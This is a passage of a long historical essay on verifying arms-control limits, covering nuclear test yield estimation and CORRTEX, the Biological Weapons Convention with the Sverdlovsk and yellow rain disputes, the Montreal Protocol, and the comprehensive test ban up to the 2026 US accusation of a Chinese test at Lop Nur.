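Combining two methods that each have an uncertainty factor of 2 gives a factor of 1.6, and combining three gives 1.5. In Nevada, where seismologists knew the yields, estimates from P-waves alone had a factor of 1.45, and a weighted combination of three kinds of measurement reduced it to 1.33. The Office thought that combining methods would give a factor of 1.5 to 1.6 in Kazakhstan, and that calibrating the site would reduce this to about 1.3.

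US officials had also come to demand more accurate yield estimates. In 1974 the Nixon and Ford administrations accepted estimates that were within a factor of two of the true yield in 90 per cent of cases. Statisticians now state uncertainty for 95 per cent of cases, so the same accuracy would today be called a factor of 2.5. The two administrations reasoned that a single test slightly over the limit would be of little value and that a series of them would be detected. By the late 1980s officials wanted a factor of 1.3, which was also the accuracy they claimed for a new measuring device of their own.

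### A cable beside the bomb

To use the device, called CORRTEX, technicians drilled a hole about ten metres from the one that held the bomb and lowered an electrical cable into it. When the bomb exploded, the shock wave crushed the cable and short-circuited it at the point the shock had reached. Instruments on the surface repeatedly measured the remaining length of cable over a few thousandths of a second, which showed how fast the shock was expanding. A larger explosion drives a faster shock. For a short interval, the shock's radius depends strongly on the yield and only weakly on the type of rock, at least in the types of rock where Americans had tested, so analysts estimated the yield by fitting a formula to the readings from that interval.

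Like seismology, this method infers yield from the motion of the ground and depends on knowing the properties of the rock, although the Reagan administration described it as a direct measurement and more reliable than seismology. For an explosion near 150 kilotons, an error of one metre in the distance between bomb and cable changes the estimate by about 50 kilotons. The estimate also depends on the time interval analysed. When analysts applied the method to PILEDRIVER, a 62-kiloton American test in granite, they got an average of 110 kilotons with an interval of 4.5 milliseconds and 60 with an interval of 3.7 milliseconds. They knew which interval to trust from earlier tests in similar rock.

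CORRTEX also needed the other side's cooperation. The crew had to know where and when the explosion would happen, so the device could measure a declared test but couldn't find a secret one. Reagan asked the Soviet Union to renegotiate the treaty around it, and critics suspected that officials liked CORRTEX because it would not help verify a complete ban. Frank Gaffney, a Pentagon official who had just left the administration, confirmed in 1988 that some of his former colleagues thought time spent on a technique irrelevant to a complete ban would make it easier "to stave off demands" for one. Gaffney opposed a ban himself, so he had no reason to invent this motive to embarrass its opponents.

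The Soviet government went along, and one of its officials told Paine that it did not want to offend the United States while seeking agreements on missiles and on forces in Europe. Van der Vink and Paine speculate that Soviet weapons designers also welcomed a diversion from pursuing a complete ban.

### The joint experiment of 1988

In 1988 each side let the other measure one of its tests. At the Nevada test site, with several dozen Soviet scientists present, CORRTEX measurements gave a yield of about 155 to 163 kilotons, above the treaty limit. The State Department declared the explosion "in conformity" with the treaty, and the chief American negotiator said its yield was clearly below the threshold. The Soviet news agency TASS reported that distant Soviet seismometers, a kind of instrument Washington had called unreliable, had measured 140 kilotons, the planned yield.

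If the true yield was 140 kilotons, the device's readings of 155 to 163 were well within its stated factor of 1.3. But the administration had treated Soviet readings above 150 as signs of cheating, and it now had to explain that such readings need not mean a violation. According to press reports, American and Soviet on-site measurements of the Soviet test in Kazakhstan that September gave 115 and 122 kilotons. Sykes found both figures consistent with the seismic formula he and his colleagues were already using for the site.

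The official results remained secret, as did the yields of five earlier tests that each government had given the other. The Soviet Union had reportedly agreed to publish its data, but the United States refused. As of late 1991, American seismologists outside the government still could not use the best calibration data their government had.

The Office of Technology Assessment had published its study for Congress that May. It concluded that calibrated seismology could match CORRTEX, and found that nearly all experts agreed existing methods could monitor a limit as low as 10 kilotons, even if the other side tried to hide its tests. It suggested starting with a 10-kiloton limit, building a network of stations inside the Soviet Union, and lowering the limit as experience accumulated. At a hearing in June, administration witnesses called the study "flawed". The committee asked for technical evidence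 and received none, and its chairman took the unusual step of criticising the witnesses in a foreword to the published transcript.

### American seismometers in Kazakhstan

By then, private scientists had obtained seismic stations inside the Soviet Union, which Kennedy's negotiators never could. In May 1986, during a 19-month Soviet pause in testing, the Natural Resources Defense Council signed an agreement with the Soviet Academy of Sciences for American and Soviet scientists to jointly run three seismic stations near each country's main test site and publish the data. The three stations in Kazakhstan were soon working, staffed partly by seismologists from the University of California at San Diego.

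Seismic stations inside the Soviet Union could record small explosions whose waves fade before reaching stations abroad. They could also record waves that travel through the crust, which gave an independent check on yield. Their presence undermined the claim that the Soviet Union would never allow such monitoring. In 1987 members of Congress proposed that the US Geological Survey install twelve stations there, and Moscow seemed willing. The White House rejected the idea while complaining that seismologists had no hard data on Soviet explosions. A year later it told Congress that stations on Soviet soil would serve "no practical purpose". In April 1988 a consortium of American universities, together with the Geological Survey, agreed with the Soviet Academy on a larger network, planned to have about twenty stations.

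The United States had missed an earlier chance to put a station in the Soviet Union. In 1979, during talks on a complete test ban, it proposed one at Obninsk, south-west of Moscow. The Soviet government accepted a few months later, but by then the United States had imposed export controls after Soviet troops entered Afghanistan, and could not supply the equipment.

### Ratification

President Ford sent the 1974 and 1976 treaties to the Senate in July 1976. Carter set them aside because he wanted a complete ban and feared that opponents would attach conditions to the treaties that would make such a ban impossible. Reagan wanted the Senate to ratify them, with better verification, before anyone discussed further limits. Both presidents therefore had a reason to leave the treaties unratified, though the American and Soviet governments said they were observing them in the meantime.

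The Senate approved both treaties unanimously on 25 September 1990, after negotiators had added long verification protocols. In the fourteen years since the limit first applied, the United States had carried out about 220 underground tests and the Soviet Union about 278. The Bush administration told the Senate that it would not consider further restrictions until it had gained experience with the new protocols, and it did not specify how long that would take. By then the limit mattered less to weapons designers than it had in 1974. Missiles had become more accurate, so they needed less powerful warheads, and designers had become better at predicting a large explosion from a smaller one.

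## 1969 to 1990: Two other limits, on biological weapons and on ozone-destroying chemicals

In April 1972, two years before they agreed on a 150-kiloton limit for nuclear tests, the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty that banned biological weapons but gave neither side a way to check on the other. In September 1987, governments agreed to limit chemicals that many scientists suspected of destroying the ozone layer, while researchers still disputed what had opened a hole in it over Antarctica. Each treaty had a serious gap in the evidence of either harm or compliance, although the long argument over nuclear tests might suggest that governments need strong evidence of both before they accept a limit.

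### A ban without inspectors

On 25 November 1969, President Nixon announced that the United States would give up all biological warfare, dispose of its stocks and keep only defensive research. The White House later extended this to toxins, which are poisons that living things produce. Britain had already proposed a treaty on biological weapons alone. According to the U.S. Department of State's account of the negotiations, the Soviet Union insisted until March 1971 that the treaty also cover chemical weapons. It then gave way, and the two superpowers submitted identical drafts that August.

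The Biological Weapons Convention bans states from making or keeping germs and toxins of types and in quantities that have no protective or peaceful justification. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine but not to fill a bomb. Goldblat (1997), in *The Biological Weapons Convention*, points out that the parties never agreed how much a legitimate programme needs and don't have to declare what they hold. A state that suspects a breach can complain to the UN Security Council, where any permanent member can veto action. The Limited Test Ban Treaty had no inspectors either, but countries could watch for explosions with satellites and seismometers. They had no similar instrument to show what another country was growing in its laboratories.

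In the spring of 1971 Henry Kissinger, in *Memorandum From the President’s Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)*, told Nixon why every American agency accepted this. Inspections could work only if they were extremely intrusive, for the Americans as well as the Soviets, and the weapons had "questionable utility". The agencies therefore considered a complaints procedure "the only attainable system and hence adequate". The United States had also already renounced the weapons, so the treaty would bind other countries while requiring little more of the United States.

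Even the best available check might not catch a violator, so the argument for banning biological weapons depended on their low military value. Goldblat reports that the negotiators thought germs too unpredictable to be of much use in combat and expected a cheat to gain no significant advantage. Chemical weapons act quickly and predictably, and governments thought it impossible to ban them without elaborate inspection. In *Memorandum From the Deputy Secretary of State (Rush)*, Rush later called the convention's verification measures "minimal" and argued that the standard for verification should depend on how useful a weapon was and how much a violation would threaten American security.

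When governments signed the treaty, they had evidence of harm, which few people disputed, but no way to check compliance. A 1969 United Nations report had concluded that the effects of some of these weapons could spread beyond their targets and reach the attacker's own country. The judgment about their military value was less certain, because it was based on the germs and techniques of the time. The treaty was meant partly to stop scientific advances from making biological weapons more attractive, and the Soviet Union was about to pursue such advances.

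### The Soviet programme

According to Zilinskas (2016), in *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia*, the Soviet Union decided between 1969 and 1971 to set up a very large new biological weapons programme. Its scientists were to use genetic engineering to make germs better suited to war. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. *Bioweapons from Russia*, in Issues in Science and Technology, counts five military facilities and nearly 50 other institutes and plants in the whole programme.

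The documents behind the decision are still secret. Zilinskas relies largely on former Biopreparat scientists, who were not cleared to know what the leadership had discussed, so his account of its motives is partly inference. He thinks the General Staff believed that the military balance favoured the United States. The biochemist Yuri Ovchinnikov, a scientific adviser to the Politburo, also wanted money for Soviet biology, which lagged behind the West. He reportedly said that the Party's Central Committee would pay for one weapon but not for ten drugs.

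Soviet officials also doubted that the Americans had stopped. In August 1972 the Soviet health minister toured former American weapons laboratories and complained that the visit was superficial. American deception may have strengthened these doubts. The Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, which summarises a book Zilinskas co-wrote, describes a covert campaign in the late 1960s that falsely hinted at a secret American germ programme. The treaty provided no inspectors, so a country that complied had no accepted way to prove it. Inspections might have removed this reason for the Soviet programme, though not Ovchinnikov's.

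### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In April and May 1979 at least 68 people died of anthrax in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak* (Wampler and Blanton, 2001) describes how the news reached Washington. A Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt printed a brief report that October. American analysts went back to satellite pictures and intercepted messages from the spring, and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around a military site called Compound 19. In March 1980 the United States accused the Soviet Union of running a biological weapons programme. Moscow replied that people had eaten contaminated meat.

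The two explanations implied different illnesses, because airborne spores enter the lungs, while contaminated meat infects the gut. The timing of the deaths was a problem for the American account, because doctors thought that inhaled anthrax appeared within days, yet people went on dying for nearly two months. American analysts suggested that the later victims had eaten meat from cattle infected by the same release. The CIA asked the Harvard biologist Matthew Meselson to review the evidence. He noted that the reports contained no evidence of intestinal anthrax and began to doubt the intelligence sources. In 1989 he told the Senate that the evidence supported the Soviet explanation.

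The dispute ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. Boris Yeltsin, the new Russian president, had been the Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979. In February 1992 he told President Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a weapons installation. Meselson took a team to the city that June and returned in 1993. Chest tissue that pathologists had kept from the victims showed the damage typical of inhaled anthrax. Rediscovered studies from the 1950s indicated that inhaled spores could take weeks to cause symptoms, so contaminated meat was not needed to explain the late deaths.

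The team also mapped where the victims had lived and worked. *The Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak of 1979* (1994) reported that most had been in a narrow zone running from the military site to the southern edge of the city. Livestock had died farther along the same line, which was parallel to the wind shortly before the outbreak. Cases caused by contaminated meat would not be expected to line up with the wind. Former staff later said that maintenance workers had failed to replace a filter in an exhaust vent.

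Even this did not prove a breach of the treaty, because the treaty allowed defensive research with anthrax. Meselson estimated that between a few milligrams and a gram of spores had escaped, which defensive research could explain. American weapons specialists thought pounds must have escaped, at least several hundred times more, which suggested production.

People from inside the programme provided the missing evidence. In October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described its work. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) published internal memos from the following months. In one, the defence minister opposed exchanging any information with the Americans because this would contradict the Soviet Union's claims that it had never had biological weapons. The American and British ambassadors protested privately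 in May 1990, and Moscow answered that August with another denial. Western experts first visited the sites in January 1991, nearly sixteen years after the convention came into force. Yeltsin ordered an end to the offensive programme in 1992.

### Yellow rain

In September 1981 Secretary of State Alexander Haig announced "physical evidence" that people in Southeast Asia had been attacked with mycotoxins, poisons that fungi make. The United States accused the Soviet Union of supplying them to its allies in Laos and Cambodia and using them in Afghanistan. Refugees described aircraft releasing a yellow substance that fell like rain, and handed in leaves and bark with yellow spots. Robinson, Guillemin and Meselson report that a laboratory in Minnesota found the toxins in several of these samples and in blood, urine or tissue from about twenty people.

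In January 1982 a British government scientist put one of the yellow samples under a microscope and found that it was mostly pollen. *The Yellow Rain Affair* (Meselson and Robinson, 2007) reports the same result for at least 100 samples from alleged attacks in Laos and Cambodia. American officials responded that the Soviets had added pollen to help the poison stay in the lungs. But the pollen came from plants common in Southeast Asia, and no two spots had the same mixture, even on a single leaf. The grains in one sample were hollow, as pollen grains are after a bee digests them.

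In March 1984 Meselson and two bee specialists stood under a swarm in northern Thailand that was flying too high to see easily. The bees dropped hundreds of thousands of yellow spots over an acre or more in a few minutes. When he and American investigators showed refugees leaves with bee droppings, the refugees said the droppings were the poison.

Katz and Singer, in *Can an attribution assessment be made for Yellow Rain?*, defend the charge but say their judgment is less than definitive. In the declassified files, 26 of 146 people tested had the toxins in their samples, while all the control samples were negative. Some environmental samples with toxin contained no pollen, and bees could not account for the reports from Afghanistan. More than 60 per cent of the refugees' reports between 1979 and 1982 matched intelligence on battles or flights.

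These are real gaps in the bee explanation, but the positive tests are weak evidence of an attack. Katz and Singer concede that the tests had few human controls, poor records of who had handled the samples, and no data on how much toxin people in the region normally carried. Goldblat reports that several other laboratories failed to confirm the first results. Aircraft would be expected nearby in a war, so the flights are weak evidence too. Bees almost certainly made the yellow spots, and nobody has shown that anyone used mycotoxins as a weapon.

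A United Nations team reached no clear answer and the convention had no inspectors, so the two sides had no agreed way to settle the matter. Washington never withdrew the charge. The yellow rain charge also weakened a sounder accusation, the one about Sverdlovsk. Wampler and Blanton think the failure of the yellow rain evidence probably deepened Meselson's doubts about Sverdlovsk.

### Chlorine and the ozone layer

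Ozone, a form of oxygen with three atoms, absorbs much of the sun's ultraviolet light high in the atmosphere. Less ozone means more ultraviolet light at the ground and more skin cancer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland argued in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) would destroy some of it. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they were so stable. For the same reason nothing broke them down near the ground, and they drifted up until ultraviolet light split off their chlorine. Then:

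Cl + O<sub>3</sub> → ClO + O<sub>2</sub>

ClO + O → Cl + O<sub>2</sub>

The chlorine atom comes out of the second reaction unchanged and can start again, so one atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

Scientists could test the reactions in a laboratory, but they could not yet distinguish a worldwide loss of ozone from natural variation, so they relied on models. The US National Academy of Sciences put the eventual loss from continued emissions at about 7 per cent in 1976, 16 per cent in 1979, between 5 and 9 per cent in 1982 and between 2 and 4 per cent in 1984. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978. As the estimates fell, pressure for further limits weakened, and the chemical company Du Pont cut back its research on substitutes.

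Each side's position in international talks also reflected what it had already done. The United States, Canada and the Nordic countries wanted others to ban spray cans, while the European Community preferred to cap production capacity, much of which its companies were not using. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that committed them to research and cooperation but set no limits.

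### The hole over Antarctica

Two months later Joseph Farman, Brian Gardiner and Jonathan Shanklin of the British Antarctic Survey published ozone readings from Halley Bay. The October average had fallen from around 300 Dobson units in the 1960s to below 200 in 1984. An ozone reading of 300 units is equivalent to a layer three millimetres thick at sea-level pressure. No model had predicted such a loss. An American satellite had also recorded the loss, but its software had flagged readings below 180 units as probable errors.

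Researchers proposed three main causes of the ozone hole: chlorine from CFCs reacting on the surfaces of polar clouds, winds bringing up air with little ozone, and nitrogen compounds formed by solar activity. In August and September 1987, NASA flew research aircraft from Chile into the hole. Where ozone fell, the instruments recorded a steep rise in chlorine monoxide, the ClO in the reactions above. NASA released the first results on 30 September, two weeks after 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol.

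### Limits that could change

Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator, later wrote that the delegates had set the ozone hole aside because nobody had explained it. The hole probably still made the public and politicians more anxious. The formal case for limits rested on the chemistry, on models, and on measurements showing that the amount of the main CFCs in the atmosphere had roughly doubled in a decade. Governments agreed to the limits before they had direct proof that CFCs had caused any ozone loss.

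Compliance with the ozone treaty was easier to measure than compliance with the ban on biological weapons. A country's consumption was its production plus imports minus exports, with each chemical weighted by how much ozone it destroyed. CFC-11 counted as 1 and CFC-113 as 0.8, so a country using 100 tonnes of each started from 180 weighted tonnes. To halve this, it could stop using CFC-113 and cut CFC-11 by 10 tonnes. Governments reported their own figures, and there were no routine international inspections. But relatively few companies made the chemicals, and air samples gave a rough check on the world total, though they could not show which country had cheated. The treaty also restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

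The drafters expected the evidence to change. Panels of experts would review the science, environmental effects, technology and economics, and from 1990 the parties would reconsider the limits at least every four years. If they could not reach consensus, a two-thirds majority that accounted for at least half of the parties' consumption of the controlled chemicals could tighten the schedule for those already listed. The change bound every party without a new ratification. Adding a chemical required an amendment, which bound only the states that ratified it.

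| Chemicals | Montreal, 1987 | London, June 1990 |
|---|---|---|
| Five main CFCs | Freeze at 1986 level from 1989, then cut 20% from 1993 and 50% from 1998 | Cut 50% by 1995 and 85% by 1997, end by 2000 |
| Halons, used in fire extinguishers | Freeze at 1986 level from 1992 | Cut 50% by 1995, end by 2000 except for essential uses |
| Carbon tetrachloride | No limit | End by 2000 |
| Methyl chloroform | No limit | End by 2005 |

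The dates in the table are for richer countries. Poorer countries with low consumption of the chemicals had ten more years to meet the limits, and in London the parties created a fund to help them pay for the change.

American companies backed international limits in 1986, partly because they feared that Washington would otherwise regulate them alone. Du Pont, the largest producer, said that it could have substitutes ready in about five years if regulation created a market for them, which made a 50 per cent cut much easier to accept. Some people attribute the treaty mainly to Du Pont because it stood to sell the substitutes at several times the price of CFCs. But industry still resisted a complete end to production. On 4 March 1988 Du Pont refused a request from three senators to stop making CFCs, saying that the science did not justify it. On 15 March a panel of more than 100 scientists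 organised by NASA reported that CFCs were the main cause of the Antarctic hole and that ozone had also declined over the northern hemisphere. Nine days later Du Pont announced that it would stop. Its commercial interests hadn't changed in those three weeks, so the new evidence is the best explanation for the timing.

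## 1990 to 2026: The comprehensive ban and the signals below its threshold

The Soviet Union carried out its last nuclear test on 24 October 1990, at its Arctic site. Testing in Kazakhstan had already stopped. After radioactive gas escaped from a test there in February 1989, the poet Olzhas Suleimenov called on television for protests, which grew into a mass movement. Kazakhstan's president closed the test site there in August 1991, and on 5 October the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, announced a one-year pause in all testing.

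### Congress stops the American tests

The American pause in nuclear testing began in Congress. *How the United States achieved its de facto nuclear test ban* (Cortright, 2025) describes how the House of Representatives voted in 1986 to cut off money for tests above one kiloton, and passed similar measures in the next two years. The Senate refused each time. In 1992 it agreed, by 68 votes to 26, to a nine-month halt, an end to all testing after 1996 and negotiations on a treaty. President George H. W. Bush opposed the measure but signed it on 2 October. Its sponsors had attached it to a spending bill that included money for Texas, his home state, and they had enough votes to override a veto.

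The collapse of the Soviet Union in 1991 is the most likely reason the Senate changed its mind. Cortright credits a long campaign of petitions and civil disobedience at the Nevada test site, which kept the proposal alive. But neither a million signatures in the mid-1980s nor the Office of Technology Assessment's 1988 finding that seismologists could monitor a limit as low as 10 kilotons had moved the Senate.

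The law allowed up to 15 more tests before the final cut-off. President Clinton held none of them and extended the pause in 1993.

### A limit of zero

Negotiations on a worldwide ban began in Geneva in January 1994, on a unanimous mandate from the UN General Assembly. The nuclear powers at first wanted to allow very small explosions, but their proposed limits ranged from the energy of a couple of kilograms of TNT to that of a few hundred tons. In August 1995 a panel of American scientists advised that tests too small to show whether a modern weapon's first stage worked would have limited value. That month France and then the United States supported a ban on nuclear explosions of any size.

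This "zero yield" standard forbids explosions that produce a self-sustaining, supercritical chain reaction, in which each round of splitting atoms sets off a larger round. Laboratories may still release some nuclear energy by crushing plutonium with ordinary explosives, provided the chain reaction dies out. The United States has held 34 of these "subcritical" tests since 1992, according to *China's Secret Nuclear Tests* (2026), a paper from the German foreign policy institute SWP. Each releases fission energy equivalent to about a tenth of a milligram of TNT.

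The treaty doesn't define the line between what it bans and what it allows. Rodgers and Bermudez point out in *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* that the negotiators chose to leave it undefined because it is so hard to draw technically. The nuclear powers say they all understand it the same way.

A limit of zero removed the need to estimate yields, which had caused much trouble under the 150-kiloton limit. But governments had set the new limit at the boundary between a chain reaction that barely sustains itself and one that barely fails to, which neither seismometers nor any other distant instrument can detect.

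### Forty-four signatures too many

The Geneva conference worked by consensus, and its talks ended in August 1996 without one (Hall, 2026, *30 years later*). India had objected to the text, so supporters took it to the General Assembly in New York, which adopted it on 10 September by a large majority.

The treaty takes effect only when 44 named states, all of which had nuclear reactors at the time, have ratified it, so any one of them can block it. Several nuclear powers insisted on this rule so that the ban would bind India, Pakistan and Israel. Nine of the 44 ratifications are missing. India, Pakistan and North Korea have not signed. China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and the United States have signed but not ratified, and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023 to match the United States. Support is nearly universal elsewhere. A 179th state ratified shortly before the treaty's thirtieth anniversary,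 according to the Russian newspaper Kommersant's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

Even so, nearly all states have behaved as though the ban were in force. The exceptions are India and Pakistan, which tested in 1998, and North Korea, which tested between 2006 and 2017.

### The network

The treaty provides for 321 monitoring stations and 16 laboratories. An organisation in Vienna, the CTBTO, has built most of them without waiting for the treaty to take effect. By February 2026, CTBTO (2026) reported, 307 of the 337 were certified and working. They use four techniques:

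- 170 seismic stations, 50 of them in a primary network, record ground waves.
- 11 stations listen for explosions under water.
- 60 stations detect infrasound, pressure waves in the air that are too low for people to hear.
- 80 stations filter the air for radioactive particles, and half of them are also meant to measure xenon.

Fission produces xenon, which hardly reacts with anything and so can seep through cracked rock that traps most other fission products. Detecting xenon can therefore show that an explosion was nuclear.

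Many primary seismic stations are arrays, groups of seismometers whose signals analysts add together. Kitov (2026) explains in *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* that this improves sensitivity by at best the square root of the number of instruments. Sixteen instruments can therefore detect a signal up to four times weaker than one can, which lowers the detection threshold by up to 0.6 magnitude units.

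The designers wanted the seismic network to catch any explosion above one kiloton. The CTBTO now puts that threshold at about 500 tons. By the formula for the main Soviet test site, these yields correspond to magnitudes of about 4.45 and 4.2. Earthquakes become steadily more common as magnitude falls, and Kitov checked whether the network's reviewed bulletin followed this rule in a region that includes north-western China. It did down to about magnitude 4.0, but below that it listed fewer events than the rule predicts, so the bulletin misses many smaller events.

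The threshold can be much lower at old test sites. Seismologists keep recordings of past explosions there and search new data for waves of the same shape. Two specialists at the Livermore laboratory, quoted in Liang (2026), *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations*, thought this could reveal explosions of a few tons or less. But detecting an event of that size is easier than identifying it.

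### A tremor in the Kara Sea

The new monitoring system faced its first serious challenge before it was finished. On 16 August 1997 stations in northern Europe recorded an event of magnitude about 3.5, which the first analyses placed close to the Russian test site on Novaya Zemlya. American officials had been watching activity at the site, and by the end of the month newspapers were reporting that the US government suspected a nuclear test. By the Kazakhstan formula, an explosion of only about 50 tons, packed tightly in hard rock, would have produced that signal.

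Using data from more stations, seismologists placed the event under the Kara Sea, more than 100 kilometres from the site. A smaller event had followed a few hours later, as an aftershock would. Paul Richards and Won-Young Kim of Columbia compared the first event's P-waves with its shear waves, the side-to-side waves that explosions should produce only weakly, and found that it looked like an earthquake.

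In November the CIA accepted an outside panel's finding that the event was neither nuclear nor connected with the test site. The experts still would not say with certainty, from seismic records alone, whether it was an earthquake or an explosion. Officials had first become suspicious because of the activity on the ground, and that suspicion influenced how they interpreted the event's uncertain location.

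### The Senate votes, and the Academies report

On 13 October 1999 the US Senate rejected the treaty, with 48 votes in favour and 51 against. Ratification required 67. Opponents argued that American warheads might become unreliable without tests and that Russia and China could cheat. Ten days earlier, newspapers had reported that the CIA could not precisely monitor very small Russian tests. Although the senators had the same information about seismometers, they divided mostly by party, with only four Republicans voting in favour and no Democrat voting against.

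The National Academy of Sciences then examined both objections. Its 2002 report concluded that the United States could keep its weapons reliable without testing. It also found that a complete network could detect explosions in hard rock down to about 100 tons across most of Europe, Asia and North America. Nobody trying to muffle a test, it concluded, could be confident of hiding an explosion larger than one or two kilotons.

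The Academies' second report, in 2012, reached similar conclusions with better data and also examined decoupling. As Liang summarises it, no test on record had exceeded the 70-fold signal reduction achieved in salt, and the reduction in other rock would be 20- to 40-fold. A cheating government would not know in advance how much the signal would be muffled.

Neither report led to another vote. President Obama took office in 2009 promising to seek ratification but never resubmitted the treaty. The reports had shown what could be hidden, but a senator could accept every number in them and still think a one-kiloton Russian test was too great a risk, or vote against the treaty for the reasons that had moved the party in 1999.

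### Six tests in North Korea

The network's best trial came from North Korea's nuclear tests. The CTBTO detected all six that the country declared, beginning with a magnitude 4.1 test in October 2006. That magnitude corresponds to about a third of a kiloton under the Kazakhstan formula, below the network's design threshold, and the network was then far from complete. Science News' *If another country tested nuclear weapons, here’s how we’d know* reports that scientists quickly identified the tests from their tremors and radioactive gases.

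The gas evidence was patchier than the seismic evidence. A station in Canada picked up xenon about two weeks after the 2006 test. No station found any after the 2009 test, and xenon from the 2013 test showed up in Japan only after nearly eight weeks.

Yields remained uncertain too. The US Geological Survey put the magnitude of North Korea's last test, in September 2017, at 6.3 (Phelan 2026, *North Korea's Underground Nuclear Tests Are Reactivating Dormant Earthquake Fault Lines*), and the CTBTO put it at 6.1. By the same formula, these magnitudes give yields of about 290 and 160 kilotons, but the difference has no legal importance under a complete ban.

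Phelan also reports that scientists have recorded 1,399 small earthquakes in the area since testing began. A tremor there is no longer a sign of a new test, so a small test is easier to hide.

On 13 May 1998 India announced two explosions of less than a kiloton. They probably took place, but no station outside India recorded them. Either the loose sand at the site muffled them or they were smaller than India said.

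Analysts could tell when a larger event near a test site was not a nuclear test. An earthquake of magnitude 4.8 struck near China's Lop Nur site in February 2022, and *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that its waves looked more like those of earlier earthquakes in the region than those of past tests. Events a hundred times weaker than this one were hard to identify.

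### The charge of February 2026

On 6 February 2026 Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the disarmament conference in Geneva that China had held secret nuclear tests. He said that one took place on 22 June 2020 and that China had used decoupling to hide it. He added that China was preparing for tests with yields of hundreds of tons.

The United States had hinted at this since 2019, when the State Department said China had "probably" carried out tests or experiments at Lop Nur the year before. It had also accused Russia of very small tests that broke the zero-yield standard. But until DiNanno's speech it had never directly accused China of violating the treaty.

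The CTBTO's head, Robert Floyd, responded the same day that the network had detected nothing CTBTO analysts considered consistent with a nuclear test, and that later analysis had not changed that. On 17 February Christopher Yeaw, an assistant secretary of state, said that a seismic station at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, some 450 miles from Lop Nur, had recorded an event of magnitude 2.75 at 9:18 Greenwich time. He saw "very little possibility that it is anything other than an explosion". Floyd then said in a second statement that the network had detected two very small events at that time, 12 seconds apart and both far below 500 tons, and that their cause could not be established from these data.

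Osugi (2026), in *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test*, finds the change between Floyd's statements hard to explain. It may reflect the difference between detecting a signal and identifying its source. Floyd's first statement was about events that looked like a nuclear test, and his second was about signals too weak to identify.

China called the charge groundless and accused Washington of inventing a pretext to resume its own tests.

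### What one station could show

NORSAR, the Norwegian institute that monitors for nuclear tests, examined the Makanchi record independently. The P-waves were strong compared with the shear waves, which fits an explosion, but earthquakes can produce the same pattern, particularly when only one good station has recorded them. Ben Dando, NORSAR's head of seismology, said the evidence was not conclusive either way (Brumfiel, 2026, *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test*).

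Small seismic events are also very common. Earthquakes become about ten times as frequent with each one-unit decrease in magnitude, so the 7,500 a year of magnitude 4 or more imply about 130,000 of magnitude 2.75 or more, or some 360 a day. To find events around Lop Nur from 21 to 23 June 2020, Kitov compared the network's data with recordings of 76 earlier events. The official bulletin listed one event in the area in that period, and Kitov's method found 30, including 12 on 22 June. Most occurred during the working hours of mines and quarries, and in places with a history of such activity. Analysts had not reviewed these automatic detections, and Kitov does not identify any of them as the alleged test.

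The location is just as uncertain. Yeaw placed the event at the test site, but the CTBTO's coordinates lie more than 100 kilometres from the site's northern edge (Rusten, 2026, *Preserving the Moratorium on Explosive Nuclear Weapons Testing*). NORSAR thought that nobody could determine the location from these records.

Much of the argument is about the 12 seconds between the two signals. SWP interprets them as an explosion followed by the collapse of the cavity, and says that neither earthquakes nor ordinary mining blasts produce this pattern. Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) reports that two closely spaced earthquakes can produce it. The collapse theory has two further weaknesses. The CTBTO's positions for the two events are about 59 kilometres apart, but a cavity has to collapse where the explosion took place. The positions could be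 wrong by that much, but then they are no evidence that the events happened at Lop Nur either. Decoupling also works best when the cavity walls spring back unbroken, so a cavity whose roof fell in within seconds probably muffled the explosion less than an intact one would have.

Steven Gibbons, one of the seismologists who studied the 2022 earthquake, found that the two signals had come from a similar direction, according to a post quoted in *That Alleged Chinese Nuclear Test* on the blog Lawyers, Guns & Money. That supports a common source but is far from establishing one.

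### How large would it have been?

Suppose the event was an explosion packed tightly in hard rock, and that the formula for the main Soviet site, m = 4.45 + 0.75 log Y, also holds at Lop Nur. A magnitude of 2.75 then gives

log Y = (2.75 − 4.45)/0.75 = −2.27

or about 0.005 kilotons, which is 5 tons. An error of 0.3 in the magnitude would make it anything from 2 to 14 tons. NORSAR's own range was 3 to 15. The Nevada formula gives 36 tons, but magnitude bias makes it a poor model for western China. All these formulas come from much larger explosions. If magnitude rose by a full unit for each tenfold increase in yield at these small sizes, the answer would be 20 tons.

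The State Department estimated the explosion at 10 tons, according to SWP. Chemical explosives can also produce a blast of this size. Christopher Wright, an independent analyst quoted in *Science*, thought a few tons of them could have produced the signal.

If the device was in a cavity, each estimate must be multiplied by the muffling factor. For tunnels, which are easier to dig than large round cavities, Kitov cites a factor of 5 to 10 from Soviet experiments with chemical explosives. The other factors come from the Academies' 2012 report.

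| Where the explosion took place | Muffling factor | If it looked like 3 tons | If it looked like 5 tons | If it looked like 15 tons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packed in rock | 1 | 3 tons | 5 tons | 15 tons |
| Tunnel | 5 to 10 | 15 to 30 | 25 to 50 | 75 to 150 |
| Large cavity in hard rock | 20 to 40 | 60 to 120 | 100 to 200 | 300 to 600 |
| Large cavity in salt | 70 | 210 | 350 | 1,050 |

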